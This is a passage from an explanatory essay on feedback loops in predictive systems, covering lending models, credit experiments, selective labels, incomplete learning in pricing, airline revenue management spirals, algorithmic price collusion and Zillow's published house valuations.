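If εβ/γ is below one, retraining converges to a single stable model, and each round multiplies the remaining distance to that model by at most εβ/γ. In the lender's example, with half the squared error as the loss, β and γ are both 1 and ε is 0.5, so the ratio is 0.5, the same as the loop gain. If any one of the conditions is not met, retraining may not converge. Perdomo and colleagues construct a case with a straight-line loss, which has no curvature, where retraining jumps between the two ends of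 the permitted range however weakly the population responds.

They also prove that stable and optimal models must be close together when sensitivity is low and the loss curves sharply. The guarantee can be loose; in the lender's example, it allows a gap of 50 percentage points, but the actual gap is 12.

None of this shows how strongly real borrowers respond. The credit simulation in the same paper assumes that applicants change features such as their number of open credit lines to look safer, and that their repayment stays the same. Measuring how interest rates affect default requires a lender to vary its rates at random.

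### Experiments with interest rates

Cost and selection both show up in ordinary records as more defaults at higher rates. In *Observing Unobservables*, Karlan and Zinman (2009) separated the two by working with a large South African lender that typically charged about 200% a year. The lender wrote to 57,533 former clients with good repayment histories, advertising a randomly chosen rate to each. After a loan officer approved their applications, 41% of clients learned that they would pay less than the advertised rate. A random 47% of clients learned that they would keep their rate on any further loans for a year, as long as they stayed in good standing.

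Comparing clients who accepted the same advertised rate but paid different actual rates isolates the effect of cost and incentives, while comparing clients who paid the same actual rate after accepting different advertised ones isolates selection. Across the experiment's 4,348 loans, both effects were weak. Cutting the actual monthly rate by one percentage point reduced the share of months in arrears by about 3%, which was only marginally significant. The estimates for the advertised rate all pointed towards riskier borrowers accepting higher rates, but none was statistically significant.

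The promise of cheaper future loans had a clearer effect, reducing default by 13% to 21% of its average level, depending on the measure. People evidently repay partly to keep their access to credit. A lender that makes clear it won't lend to a borrower again may therefore remove one of the borrower's reasons for repaying the current loan.

These borrowers had all repaid this lender before, so it had already screened out many bad risks, and selection may be stronger among new customers. The lender tried to test this by sending 3,000 letters to strangers from a purchased mailing list, but only one of them borrowed.

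A much larger and longer experiment in Mexico measured how the cost of borrowing affects default. Castellanos, Jiménez-Hernández and colleagues (2025), in *Contract Terms, Employment Shocks, and Default in Credit Cards*, studied 144,000 existing holders of a card for borrowers with little or no credit history. From 2007 to 2009, the bank randomly assigned them annual rates of 15%, 25%, 35% or 45%, and minimum monthly payments of 5% or 10% of the debt. Among those with a 45% rate and a 5% minimum payment, 19% defaulted within 26 months. Cutting the rate to 15% reduced this by 2.5 percentage points.

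That is far less than experts had expected. Regulators at Mexico's central bank predicted that the cut would reduce default by 8.6 points after 18 months, but default fell by 1.03 points. The cut had no detectable effect on the newest customers, who had held the card for 6 to 11 months, although they defaulted about twice as often as the longest-standing ones. This counts against the self-fulfilling account, because lenders know least about new borrowers and are most likely to misprice their credit.

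The rate cut may have had a small effect on default because it changed cardholders' cash flow by less than losing a job did. Losing a formal job raised default by 7.6 percentage points over 18 months, about seven times the effect of the rate cut over the same period. Castellanos and colleagues estimate that interest, minimum payments and job loss all had similar effects for each peso of lost cash. Cardholders on the lower rate spent more but still owed less overall, and the fall in default was concentrated among people who had been using most of their credit limit.

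More than half of the effect appeared after month 18, so a lender that retrains on 12 or 18 months of outcomes would underestimate how much its rates contribute to default.

These results allow a rough estimate of the loop gain. A change of 2.5 points in default for 30 points of interest is about 0.08 points of default per point of interest. If a lender adds one point to the annual rate for each extra point of predicted default, the gain is 0.08 and a constant bias ends up about 9% larger. The stylised lender above had a gain of 0.5, which would double the bias.

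Other studies imply very different gains. Castellanos and colleagues compare elasticities, the percentage change in default for a 1% change in the interest rate. Their own estimate is 0.20, and they report 2.2 from Adams and colleagues (2009), 1.8 from a later study by Karlan and Zinman (2019), 0.27 from the South African experiment and 0.01 from DeFusco and colleagues (2022). The table shows the loop gain each implies for a lender with the Mexican card's 19% default rate and 45% interest rate.

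| Elasticity | Implied loop gain | Constant bias multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 0.93 | 14 |
| 1.8 | 0.76 | 4.2 |
| 0.27 | 0.11 | 1.13 |
| 0.20 | 0.08 | 1.09 |
| 0.01 | 0.004 | 1.00 |

The conversion is crude because each elasticity comes from a different market and time span, but the results range from a loop that hardly matters to one that is close to runaway. A lender can't assume it is at either end and would have to measure the response among its own borrowers. The Mexican figure also excludes selection, because everyone in the experiment already had the card.

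### What a default mark does

A default makes later borrowing much harder. Castellanos and colleagues estimate that defaulting reduced the chance of having a new loan a year later by 65 percentage points. They used the randomly assigned contract terms to isolate the effect of default, which works only if those terms affected later borrowing only through default. Borrowers who lose access to banks may pay far more elsewhere. In a Mexican household survey, informal loans cost an average of 291% a year, 86 percentage points more than formal ones.

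However, people could borrow less after a default because of the trouble that caused the default as well as the mark on their credit file. Garmaise and Natividad (2017), in *Consumer Default, Credit Reporting, and Borrowing Constraints*, used banking regulations and currency movements in Peru to identify people whose credit rating fell because of bad luck. Those people borrowed less for three years. Among borrowers with severe delinquencies, the downgrade itself accounted for 25% to 65% of the fall in borrowing, depending on how long afterwards borrowing is measured.

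The study, as quoted in UCLA Anderson Review, calls this a "downward spiral in financial consequences". The phrase describes a loss of credit, which need not lead to further default. The borrowers responded by paying down their most troubled loans, which would make another default less likely. But they were also more likely to leave the credit market, and people who leave produce no new repayment records that could improve their rating.

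Evidence from Chile suggests that removing bad marks can increase default, the opposite of what we would expect if the marks caused default by cutting people off from credit. *The value of a good credit reputation* studies a lender that offered lower instalments to customers who were already in default. Those who owed more than an arbitrary cutoff also got a clean public repayment record, so people just above the cutoff can be compared with people just below it. Borrowers were willing to pay the equivalent of 11% of their monthly income for the clean record. Those who got it used it to borrow more from other banks, and they defaulted more.

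So other lenders had been getting accurate information from the mark, which had also been limiting how much these people could borrow. The result applies only to customers who had already defaulted once and whose debts were near the cutoff. It remains plausible that being turned down by mistake could lead someone who has never missed a payment to default, but none of these studies tests that.

### Loans that lower the borrower's score

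Approving a loan can also harm the borrower. Suppose repayment raises a credit score by 50 points and default lowers it by 100. A loan then raises the borrower's expected score only if the chance of repayment is above two-thirds. In a group that repays 60% of the time, lending lowers scores by 10 points on average.

The lender in the previous section broke even at a repayment rate of 84.7%, so it wouldn't knowingly lend to this group. It might do so if its model were too optimistic, or if it had committed to approving equal shares of two groups. She and colleagues describe the second case. A lender approves more applicants from a lower-scoring group to close a gap, more of them default, their scores fall, and the gap widens. Loans to applicants with a repayment chance between 66.7% and 84.7% also lose the lender money, but they raise the applicants' scores on average.

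Liu, Dean and colleagues drew attention to such effects in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018). In *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) credit that work with showing that decisions which are fair in every round can still produce unfair results over time, because the population changes in response. A change in credit score is only part of a loan's effect on the borrower, who may have needed what the money paid for more than a good credit record.

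Valdrighi and colleagues add that a lender can misjudge the gap between groups if it sees outcomes only for the loans it grants. Suppose it approves 60 of 100 applicants from group A and 30 of 100 from group B, and 90% of the loans in each group are repaid. The groups look equally creditworthy. But if 20 of the 40 refused applicants from A and 21 of the 70 from B would have repaid, the repayment rates across all applicants would be 74% and 48%. Equality of opportunity, a common fairness measure, compares approval rates among people who would repay. When calculated only from approved applicants, that rate is always 100%, so the measure can't reveal a difference between the groups.

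Filling in the missing outcomes with predictions helps only if the predictions are good. The measured gap equals the true gap plus a bias. To find the bias, multiply each group's refusal rate by the average prediction error for its refused applicants, then subtract B's result from A's. If a model predicts that 40% of refused applicants in both groups would repay, it is 10 points too low for A and 10 too high for B. The bias is then −4 − 7 = −11 points, and the measured gap is 15 points instead of 26. A lender could reduce the measured gap further by refusing more A applicants whose chance of repaying it underestimates, or more B applicants whose chance it overestimates.

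The remedy in that paper is an algorithm that limits both this bias and the measured gap. In partly simulated tests, it did about as well as an algorithm given everyone's true outcome.

### Retraining when some of the responses are invisible

The convergence theorem assumes that the lender sees how the whole population responds. Valdrighi and colleagues drop this assumption in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*. They propose keeping refused applicants in the training data and replacing each missing outcome with a range, because retraining on accepted cases alone can fail badly, as their example in the previous section showed.

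The range comes from an assumption that similar people repay at similar rates. Suppose the chance of repayment can change by at most half a percentage point for each point of credit score, and accepted applicants with a score of 700 repay 88% of the time. Refused applicants with a score of 680 must then repay between 78% and 98% of the time. For them, the lender trains on a worst-case loss:

loss if the applicant defaults + log(e^(lΔ) + e^(uΔ))

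Here l and u are the ends of the range, and Δ is the loss if the applicant repays minus the loss if the applicant defaults. The formula is a smooth approximation of the loss at whichever end of the range is worse for the model, and it is never smaller than the true expected loss.

The resulting models may not converge, but they stay near the stable model that full information would have produced. If one round of retraining with ranges differs from one with full outcomes by at most κ, their distance from that stable model is eventually at most κ/(1 − η), where η is the contraction ratio εβ/γ. This bound has the same form as the earlier formula for a constant push, s/(1 − g), so a strong performative loop magnifies the harm from missing outcomes.

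Valdrighi and colleagues tested the new method on a simulated lender with 100,000 applicants a round for 400 rounds, using American credit-score data for the starting population. After each round, scores rose for people who were more likely than not to repay and fell for the rest, and the change was larger for those the model rated highly. The new method came closest to the stable model the lender would have reached if it could see every outcome. Training only on accepted loans produced a model further from it, and adding accepted loans from earlier rounds hardly helped. A standard correction diverged, as one would expect, because it needs every applicant to have some chance of a loan and a strict cutoff gives some applicants none.

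The test is less informative about good borrowers whom a lender wrongly refuses. By the end, the refused applicants' average chance of repaying was somewhere between 16% and 24%, so most of those refusals were right. The method also does little for an individual whose prospects are uncertain. An applicant considered alone, with a chance of repaying between 70% and 85%, would get a prediction of about 77%, still below the earlier lender's cutoff. An applicant about whom nothing was known would get a prediction of 50%.

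The method also requires a limit on how quickly repayment can change between similar people, and the lender can't estimate this from accepted loans for the part of the population that never gets loans. Setting the limit 50% too high or too low made little difference in the simulation. The researchers also estimated it from 2,000 randomly approved applicants, which required the lender to make those loans. Their estimate was nearly twice the true value, but the average loss rose by only 0.001.

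## How does a pricing system come to believe a wrong account of demand?

A lender doesn't learn whether an applicant it refused would have repaid, but a shop sees how much it sells at whatever price it posts. The shop can still misjudge demand, meaning how its sales depend on price. It may settle on a price at which sales match its wrong estimate. It may use a model that ignores how customers switch between its own products, and retraining that model can make things worse. Or it may overlook rivals whose prices move with its own. Researchers have shown that each of these can happen in simplified markets, but there is little evidence of how often they happen to real sellers.

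### A price at which sales reveal nothing

Suppose a shop knows from long experience that it sells 100 units a week at a price of 10, and that sales fall by some unknown amount b for each unit it adds to the price. At a price of p it sells 100 − b(p − 10) units on average, and its revenue is highest at

p = 5 + 50/b.

If the shop estimates b at 10, the best price is 10. It charges 10 and sells 100 units a week, as it expected. But it would sell 100 units at that price whatever b was, so these sales can't correct its estimate. If b is truly 5, the best price is 15, at which the shop would sell 75 units and earn 1,125 a week instead of 1,000. It forgoes 125 a week indefinitely while its sales forecasts stay accurate.

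One bad week can give the shop a wrong account of demand. Suppose it starts at a price of 12, where it sells 90 units a week on average, but sells only 80 in the first week. It attributes the 20 missing sales to the 2 extra units of price, estimates b at 10 and cuts the price to 10. If weekly sales follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, there is a 16% chance that the shop will estimate b at 10 or more after the first week.

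The estimate is unlikely to be exactly 10, but an estimate close to 10 is enough to slow learning. If the shop sells 82 units in the first week, it estimates b at 9 and charges 10.56. The information in a week's sales grows with the square of the price's distance from 10, so a week at 10.56 gives the shop about a thirteenth as much information as a week at 12. Many such weeks could still bring the estimate back to 5. But if random variation moves the price closer to 10 first, each further week gives the shop even less information.

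This is incomplete learning, in which estimates settle on a wrong value because the decisions they lead to yield no correcting data. Keskin and Zeevi (2017), in *On Incomplete Learning and Certainty-Equivalence Control*, analyse a general version of the problem and prove that a greedy policy has only two possible long-run outcomes. For the shop, the outcome depends on whether the sum of the squared distances between its weekly prices and 10 grows without limit. If it does, the estimate reaches the truth. If the sum levels off instead, the estimate settles on the uninformative value. They also prove that this second outcome has some chance of occurring whenever the policy can reach an uninformative value.

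The proof doesn't establish how large that chance is. In one simulated example, where the true value was 2.5 and the uninformative value was 1, about 20% of 2,000 runs ended up at 1. Extending the runs from 10,000 periods to 30,000 didn't move them away from 1. In another example, where the response to the decision was not a straight line, the share was 30%.

### When the seller doesn't know any point on the demand curve

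The shop in the example had one reliable fact, its sales at a price of 10. A seller without such a fact has to estimate both the level and slope of demand, so it can be wrong in many more ways. The true demand in the example is 150 − 5p, and the table shows three estimates that would each appear correct.

| Estimated demand | Price that looks best | Predicted sales | Actual average sales | Revenue |
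|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 − 7.5p | 12 | 90 | 90 | 1,080 |
| 150 − 5p | 15 | 75 | 75 | 1,125 |
| 120 − 3.33p | 18 | 60 | 60 | 1,080 |

Only the middle row is right, but a seller using any of the three would see its predictions come true. Every other price at which the shop would sell something also has a self-confirming estimate.

Den Boer and Zwart (2014), in *Simultaneously Learning and Optimizing Using Controlled Variance Pricing*, prove that a greedy seller of this kind may never reach the best price. They assume the seller has set a highest acceptable price, and show that an unlucky run of sales can push the price to that limit in the third period and hold it there forever. They concede that the chance of this may be very small and that a manager who saw it happen would raise the limit. More seriously, their simulations suggest, though they don't prove, that prices can also settle between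 the seller's upper and lower limits, and that the final price is practically never the best one.

In 1976, Anderson and Taylor simulated a decision-maker who adjusts an input to bring an output to a known target, and conjectured that greedy adjustment would find the right input. Lai and Robbins disproved this in 1982, in the first proof of this kind. According to den Boer and Zwart, the proof showed that for some true values the input can settle at the wrong level.

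Maximizing revenue is harder than hitting a sales target because the shop doesn't know how many units it should aim to sell. If its goal were to sell exactly 75 units, it would have succeeded as soon as it predicted 75 and sold 75, even with the wrong demand curve. When its goal is the most revenue, the shop can't tell from accurate predictions whether it has succeeded.

### When learning corrects itself

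A greedy seller doesn't always get stuck. If the shop in the first example knew that b was between 2 and 8, it would never charge less than 11.25, and every week's sales would give it some information about b. Keskin and Zeevi prove that the estimate then converges to the true value, because the uninformative value is outside the permitted range. A shop that knew the slope of demand but not its level would also be safe, since sales at any price would help it estimate the level.

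Limited stock can also help a seller learn demand. The best price for a seller with a fixed stock and a deadline depends on how much stock is left, so its prices vary without deliberate experiments. *Learning to bid and bundle* (Mohammadi, 2026) cites a 2015 result by den Boer and Zwart that a slightly modified greedy policy learns on its own in this situation if the selling season repeats.

Changes in demand often don't have the same effect. When Keskin and Zeevi let the true value move up and down within fixed limits, about 20% of runs still got stuck. When it moved at random without limits, about 45% got stuck, because it kept returning to near the uninformative value. Only a steady movement away from that value helped, and then more than 96% of runs tracked the true value. For the shop, that would mean customers who care less and less about price, so that the best price moves ever further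 from 10.

A shop can also discard old data. Near a price of 10, the last few weeks' sales give a very unsteady estimate of b, so a shop that relies on them will tend to move its price away from 10 and start learning again. Keskin and Zeevi prove that using a suitable amount of recent data prevents incomplete learning in stable and slowly changing markets. Deliberate price experimentation is the more common remedy, but it has its own drawbacks.

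How well a greedy policy does can depend on its starting beliefs. Mohammadi simulated an online florist that bids for search advertisements and discounts a vase sold with its bouquets. In a strong market, the greedy policy's own plans kept producing useful data, and over 500 seasons it lost $11 compared with a florist that knew demand from the start. A policy that explored lost $25. But when the florist started out believing there was only a 2% chance that clicks responded well to bids, the greedy policy never bid, so it never learned that advertising paid and gave up more than half the attainable revenue every season.

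Getting stuck is sometimes reasonable. The term "incomplete learning" goes back to Rothschild, who showed in 1974 that even a seller who experiments optimally may never find the best option. If the seller values present profit above future profit, learning more can eventually cost more than it is worth. The shop losing 125 a week is in that position only if trying another price for a few weeks would be very expensive.

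### How retraining can empty an airline's full-fare cabin

In the examples so far, the seller's formula was right and only its estimates were wrong. If the formula is wrong as well, retraining can do more damage than leaving the model alone. Kleywegt, Cooper and Homem-de-Mello show this for airlines in *Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management* (2004).

Suppose an airline sells seats on a flight at a full fare of £100 and a discount fare of £70. Discount customers tend to book early, so the airline reserves some seats for people who will pay the full fare later, and stops selling discount tickets when only those seats remain. Littlewood's rule, a standard method from 1972, determines how many to reserve. The airline keeps reserving seats as long as the next one has at least a 70% chance of selling at the full fare, because a 70% chance of £100 is worth as much as a certain £70.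 To use the rule, the airline must estimate how many people will want full-fare tickets.

The airline estimates full-fare demand from past full-fare sales. But some customers pay the full fare only when no discount tickets are left. Full-fare sales therefore depend on how many seats the airline reserved, and the rule does not account for this effect.

Suppose each flight has 100 seats and 90 customers. Sixty are flexible and book first, and the other 30 book later and buy only full-fare tickets. To keep the arithmetic simple, the airline reserves 80 seats for full-fare tickets on the first flight, then reserves as many on each later flight as it sold at full fare on the previous one.

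| Flight | Seats reserved | Discount tickets sold | Full-fare tickets sold | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 20 | 70 | £8,400 |
| 2 | 70 | 30 | 60 | £8,100 |
| 3 | 60 | 40 | 50 | £7,800 |
| 4 | 50 | 50 | 40 | £7,500 |
| 5 | 40 | 60 | 30 | £7,200 |
| 6 | 30 | 60 | 30 | £7,200 |

The airline could have earned £9,000 by selling no discount tickets. Each time it reduces the number of reserved seats, another ten flexible customers can buy at a discount, and the airline mistakes the fall in full-fare sales for a fall in demand. The loop gain is 1 because any reduction carries over in full to the next flight, and the flexible customers lower the number by a further ten seats each time. The decline stops only when all the flexible customers are paying the discount fare.

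Airlines often adjust their sales records for customers who were turned away from full flights, a correction known as unconstraining. It wouldn't help in this example, because every flight has empty seats and nobody is turned away. The customers who would have paid full fare bought discount tickets instead.

Kleywegt and colleagues give a more realistic example with random demand and Littlewood's actual rule. On average, 50 customers who want only discount tickets arrive first, followed by 50 flexible customers and then 50 who want only full-fare tickets. The airline's model wrongly assumes 75 discount customers followed by 75 full-fare customers. The fare ratio is the same as above, and the plane again has 100 seats.

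The best decision is to reserve 95 seats, but the wrong model, without retraining, gives 70. When the airline updates this number from its own full-fare sales, it falls to essentially zero, the worst possible value. Ignoring random variation in the number of customers, and using the £100 and £70 fares, revenue would be about £9,850 with 95 seats reserved, £9,100 with 70 and £7,000 with none. The original model's error therefore costs the airline about £750 a flight, and retraining costs it another £2,100.

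A second problem is that these flights are usually full, so the airline can rarely sell more full-fare tickets than it reserved seats for. It can learn from its sales that it reserved too many seats, but seldom that it reserved too few.

The decline may take a long time. The simulation starts with all 100 seats reserved and covers 2,000 flights, which would take a weekly service 38 years. The decline is much faster under my simplified airline-style rule in the table because that rule uses only the latest flight, so the speed depends heavily on how much weight an airline gives to new data.

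The effect depends on the airline's model being wrong. Suppose there are no flexible customers, all discount customers book first, and the airline can count everyone who wants a full-fare ticket. Then the number of seats it reserves doesn't affect its data, so Littlewood's rule works as intended and retraining does no harm.

The evidence for the spiral is mainly theorems and simulations. In the journal version of the work, Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt (2006) attribute the spiral to incorrect assumptions about customer behaviour. According to the conference paper, some practitioners already knew of it. The closest field evidence comes from *Managing Airfares Under Competition* (2023), an experiment with an airline on 5,000 itineraries. It found that the airline's method for choosing its set of possible fares, which ignored quality differences between airlines, led to a suboptimal path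 of prices. So a pricing system that leaves out something customers care about can lose money in practice, but the experiment didn't test whether retraining makes the loss grow.

### When rivals' prices move together

A seller can also misread demand because it ignores its competitors. Suppose two shops sell similar products, and each one's sales are

0.48 − 0.9 × own price + 0.6 × rival's price.

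If one shop raises its price by 0.1 and the other doesn't, the first shop's sales fall by 0.09. If both raise their prices by 0.1, its sales fall by only 0.03, because its customers have less reason to leave. If the shop's price always moves with its rival's but it doesn't track the rival, it will therefore conclude that its sales fall by 0.3 for each unit it adds to its price, instead of 0.9. It greatly underestimates how much its customers care about its price, so it charges too much.

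These numbers come from simulations in *Algorithmic Collusion* (Hansen, Misra and Pai, 2021). The competitive price, at which neither shop could gain by changing its price alone, is 0.4. A monopolist selling both products would charge 0.8, the price that maximises the shops' combined profit. The online appendix to *Algorithmic Collusion* (2020) shows that shops whose past prices moved in perfect step would estimate the effect at 0.3 and charge 0.8. If their past prices were unrelated, they would correctly estimate it at 0.9 and settle at 0.4, even though they still ignored each other.

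When both shops charge 0.8, each earns 0.192 per period. If one cut its price to 0.53 while the other stayed at 0.8, it would earn 0.256, a third more. Neither discovers this because whenever one cuts its price, the other does too. The shops don't need to communicate or share data for this to happen, whereas American authorities accused landlords of pooling private information through RealPage's rent-setting software.

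This does not explain why independent shops' prices would move together. Hansen and colleagues simulated two shops that each chose among 91 prices with an upper confidence bound algorithm. For each price, the algorithm takes the average profit so far and adds a bonus that is larger for prices it has seldom tried, which makes it explore. It then posts the price with the highest total. A true monopolist using this algorithm reached the right price at every level of noise they tested.

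With two shops, prices ended close to the competitive 0.4 after two million periods when the random variation in profits was large, and close to 0.8 when it was small.

They prove an extreme case with no random variation and only two prices, say 0.4 and 0.8. Each shop tries both prices in the first two periods. If the shops try them in the same order, both record a profit of 0.144 at the low price and 0.192 at the high one. If they try them in opposite orders, both record 0.24 at the low price and nothing at the high one. Either way, the shops have identical records and the same algorithm, so they make the same choice in every later period. From then on, they only compare both charging 0.4 with both charging 0.8, and charging 0.8 is more profitable. The share of periods in which they charge the low price shrinks towards zero.

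Random variation breaks the pattern by giving the two shops different records. They then try prices at different times, and each finds that it does better by undercutting the other. The variation seems to matter most early on, when the shops have little data. In further simulations, reported in the online appendix, the median price ended between 0.47 and 0.76 when the variation faded over time, and between 0.44 and 0.53 when it grew.

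Prices also depended on which algorithms the shops used. When both shops chose a random price 1% of the time and otherwise the price with the best average profit, prices were competitive at every level of noise. When one shop used the original algorithm and the other matched its price, prices ended at the monopoly level every time.

Greedy sellers can also end up above the competitive price. The online appendix summarises a 2015 paper by Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt on two sellers that each fit a straight line to their own sales and prices. If the sellers know the true effect of their own price and estimate only the level of demand, they reach the competitive price. If they know the level and estimate the effect, they reach the monopoly price. If they know neither, they can end up above or below the competitive price, depending on where they start.

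### Which experiments lead to which prices

*Conjectural Variations in Competitive Dynamic Pricing* (Light and Wang, 2026) gives a more general account, covering any number of sellers and many kinds of demand. Each seller varies its price slightly around a central value, fits a straight line to its sales, and moves the central value part of the way towards the price that now looks best. It may see all, some or none of its rivals' prices. The price changes get smaller over time, and the seller collects more data before each update.

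For a seller that sees no rival's price, the result depends on how its rivals' experiments move with its own. With two similar sellers, let r be the average change in the rival's price when a seller raises its own by one unit. The seller then estimates the effect of its own price as

true own effect − r × effect of the rival's price.

Applied to the two shops above, this gives the following resting prices.

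| r | Estimated loss of sales per unit of own price | Resting price |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.2 | 0.32 |
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.80 |

Light and Wang prove that prices converge to such a resting point if each seller's sales respond strongly enough to its own price compared with its rivals' prices. For these two shops, the condition holds when r is positive and below two-thirds. Above that, the resting point still exists, but the proof doesn't guarantee that the shops will reach it.

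Prices end at the competitive level when every seller records all its rivals' prices and includes them in its model, even if all the sellers experiment at the same time. They also end there when the price changes a seller can see are unrelated to the experiments of the rivals it can't see. Prices end above the competitive level when sellers see no rivals' prices, their experiments are positively correlated, and a higher price at one seller makes it profitable for the others to charge more too.

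Sellers that track only some of their rivals can end up charging less than the competitive price. Suppose two small sellers both track a large one but not each other. Each small seller's price experiments have a correlation of 0.6 with the large seller's and 0.2 with the other small seller's. The large seller's influence alone would produce a correlation of 0.36 between the two small sellers, which is higher than the actual 0.2. Once the large seller's price is accounted for, the small sellers' prices therefore tend to move in opposite directions, with a partial correlation of −0.25. As a result, each small seller overestimates how many sales it would lose by raising its price, and charges too little. Giving sellers more information about their rivals can thus move prices past the competitive level before full information brings them back to it.

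There is some evidence that real sellers change their prices at the same times. Light and Wang point out that many sellers use the same repricing services, and that Amazon limits how often sellers' software can send requests, which encourages sellers to update prices in batches. They also cite a 2025 study by Musolff, which found that repricing tools on Amazon often reset prices at night. These findings make correlated price changes plausible, but they don't show that sellers misjudged demand as a result.

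Hansen and colleagues looked for signs of the mechanism in Amazon price data for 830 popular products from 2014 and 2015. For each product, they measured how closely the prices of the two most prominent sellers moved together. The correlations clustered near zero and near one, as in their simulations. Among the quarter of products with the steadiest demand, judged by the flow of new reviews, the two sellers' prices were higher relative to other sellers' and tended to be more correlated. Only the difference in relative prices was statistically significant.

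Those patterns fit the theory, but the researchers don't claim that the theory explains them. They couldn't see which algorithms the sellers used, what their costs were or how much they sold. For instance, two sellers who buy from the same wholesaler would change their prices together whenever the wholesaler did, even if both had estimated demand correctly.

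## Do published house valuations feed back into house prices?

Zillow, an American property website, publishes estimates of what houses are worth, but owners and buyers agree on the actual prices, unlike the shops and airlines in the previous section, which set their own. The estimates still influence prices because people take some notice of them, and Zillow then uses those prices in its next estimates. The measured loop gain appears to be below one, so a single error should fade. How far below one is much less certain, because two teams studying the same cities got very different results.

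### How a valuation returns to the algorithm

Zillow publishes a valuation, called the Zestimate, for 104 million American homes. *Does Human-algorithm Feedback Loop Lead To Error Propagation?* (Fu, Jin and Liu, 2023) follows the Zestimate through a sale. An owner looks at it before choosing a listing price. Once the home is listed, Zillow updates the Zestimate to account for that price. Buyers see both numbers and make offers. The sale price is then used in the Zestimates of that home and of similar homes nearby, whose owners may be about to sell.

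Zillow's accuracy figures reflect part of this loop. In March 2022, it reported that its Zestimates had a median error of 1.9% for homes on the market and 6.9% for all others. *GenZ* (2025) attributes the smaller error to the listing price, which the algorithm can use once a home is for sale. The owner may have chosen that price after looking at an earlier Zestimate.

### Changes to the algorithm as an experiment

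Homes with high Zestimates, Zillow's published valuations, sell for more, but that would be true even if nobody looked at the Zestimates. To find out whether the Zestimate itself affects prices, Fu and colleagues tracked about 800,000 homes in Austin, Boston and Pittsburgh, roughly every two weeks from March 2019 to March 2021. They recorded the Zestimates that people saw at the time, which Zillow's history charts may not show because the company sometimes recalculates past values with its latest algorithm.

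Zillow made major changes to the Zestimate algorithm in April, June and October 2019. Suppose a new version puts more value on a second bathroom, so that the Zestimates of two-bathroom houses jump by 3%. Buyers' tastes are unlikely to change on the same day, so if the owners of those houses then start asking for more than other owners do, the Zestimate is probably the reason. Fu and colleagues used only the changes in Zestimates that they could predict from recorded features such as bathrooms.

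Across 17,364 homes listed in 2019, a 1% higher Zestimate led to a 0.733% higher listing price. The effect was 0.579% among homes listed within about a month of an update, where the assumption about tastes is most likely to hold.

Among homes with the same listing price, a 1% higher Zestimate after listing raised the sale price by 0.081%. This result is less secure. It comes from 1,059 sales in Boston and Pittsburgh and leaves out Texas, which doesn't require sellers to disclose sale prices. Without the June update, the effect fell to 0.054% and was no longer statistically significant. The researchers found no clear effect on whether a home sold.

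### One turn of the loop

Fu and colleagues estimated how listing prices feed back into Zestimates by comparing homes recorded one day before listing with homes recorded one day after. A 1% higher listing price went with a 0.539% higher Zestimate before listing and a 0.565% higher Zestimate after. They used the 0.565% figure in their simulation.

Most of that 0.565 can't be an effect of the listing price, since the 0.539 was there before Zillow had that price. But the true effect could be larger than 0.565. In Pittsburgh, the average Zestimate rose from $223,000 before listing to $249,000 afterwards, closing about 85% of the gap to the average listing price of $253,000. Some of that rise may come from agents updating a home's details when they list it.

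Suppose a Zestimate is 10% too high. The owner lists the home for 7.3% more than they otherwise would. If the 0.565 figure is accurate, the higher list price raises the updated Zestimate by 4.1%, so about 41% of the original error feeds back into the same home's valuation before anyone has bought it. The updated Zestimate then adds about 0.3% to the sale price directly.

The higher listing price may add much more. In the same data, homes with a 1% higher listing price sold for 0.939% more. If that also holds for listing prices inflated by a mistaken Zestimate, the higher listing price would raise the sale price by another 6.9%, for a total of 7.2%. But it may not hold, because owners often ask for more because of something buyers can see, such as a new kitchen, and buyers may bargain harder when they see no reason for the higher price.

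The error then spreads to the valuations of neighbouring homes. Malik and Manzoor (2023), in *Does Machine Learning Amplify Pricing Errors in the Housing Market?*, compared pairs of similar homes in which a new sale entered one home's comparison group but not the other's. When the group's average sale price rose by 1%, the home's Zestimate rose by 0.66% to 0.83%.

They also measured the effect of Zestimates on sale prices in a different way, by comparing homes whose Zestimates Zillow later revised downwards with homes whose Zestimates it later revised upwards. The average errors in the two groups differed by 14.2 percentage points, but sale prices differed by only 2.2%, so sale prices reflected about 15% of the error. The table combines three possible sale-price responses with the measured effect on neighbours' Zestimates.

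| Rise in sale price for a 1% higher Zestimate | Loop gain | Constant bias multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08%, with the listing price held fixed | 0.05–0.07 | 1.06–1.07 |
| 0.15%, as Malik and Manzoor found | 0.10–0.12 | 1.11–1.14 |
| 0.72%, if the listing price carries through fully | 0.48–0.60 | 1.9–2.5 |

These are rough figures. They leave out the listing prices of nearby homes, which Zillow also uses, so the figures in the first two rows may be too low.

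The two teams disagree most about listing prices. Malik and Manzoor found that the 14.2-point difference in Zestimates raised listing prices by only 1.4%, a response of about 0.10, compared with 0.733 for Fu and colleagues. Both teams used Zillow's updates in the same three cities at about the same time, so the two results are hard to reconcile. The response also seems to vary with the size of the home. Malik and Manzoor estimated it at about 0.5 for small homes, which tend to be more standardised, and 0.1 for large ones.

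### Why an error fades

Fu and colleagues simulated a market of 10,000 comparable homes, each worth 100. After 20 weeks, they added random errors that made the Zestimates 20% too high on average. Listing and sale prices jumped, then returned to normal after about 60 weeks. When they instead raised the prices of one week's sales by 20%, the effect disappeared in about 20 weeks.

The error faded partly because each response in the chain was smaller than the change that caused it. Averaging also helped, since a home's Zestimate depends on many others and their errors partly cancel. When the added errors averaged zero, average prices hardly changed. Real markets have further safeguards. For instance, Zillow is more likely to hide a Zestimate that is far from the listing price.

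However, the simulation leaves out the link from listing prices to sale prices, which the researchers estimated at 0.939 in a regression. If the simulation included that link, a 10% error would still raise sale prices by less than 10%, so the error should fade, but more slowly.

The simulation also tests only a one-off error, whereas a constant bias would persist. If the algorithm always overvalued houses beside a railway by 2% because its data omit train noise, feedback would increase the overvaluation until it settled at about 2.2% with a gain of 0.1, or 5% with a gain of 0.6.

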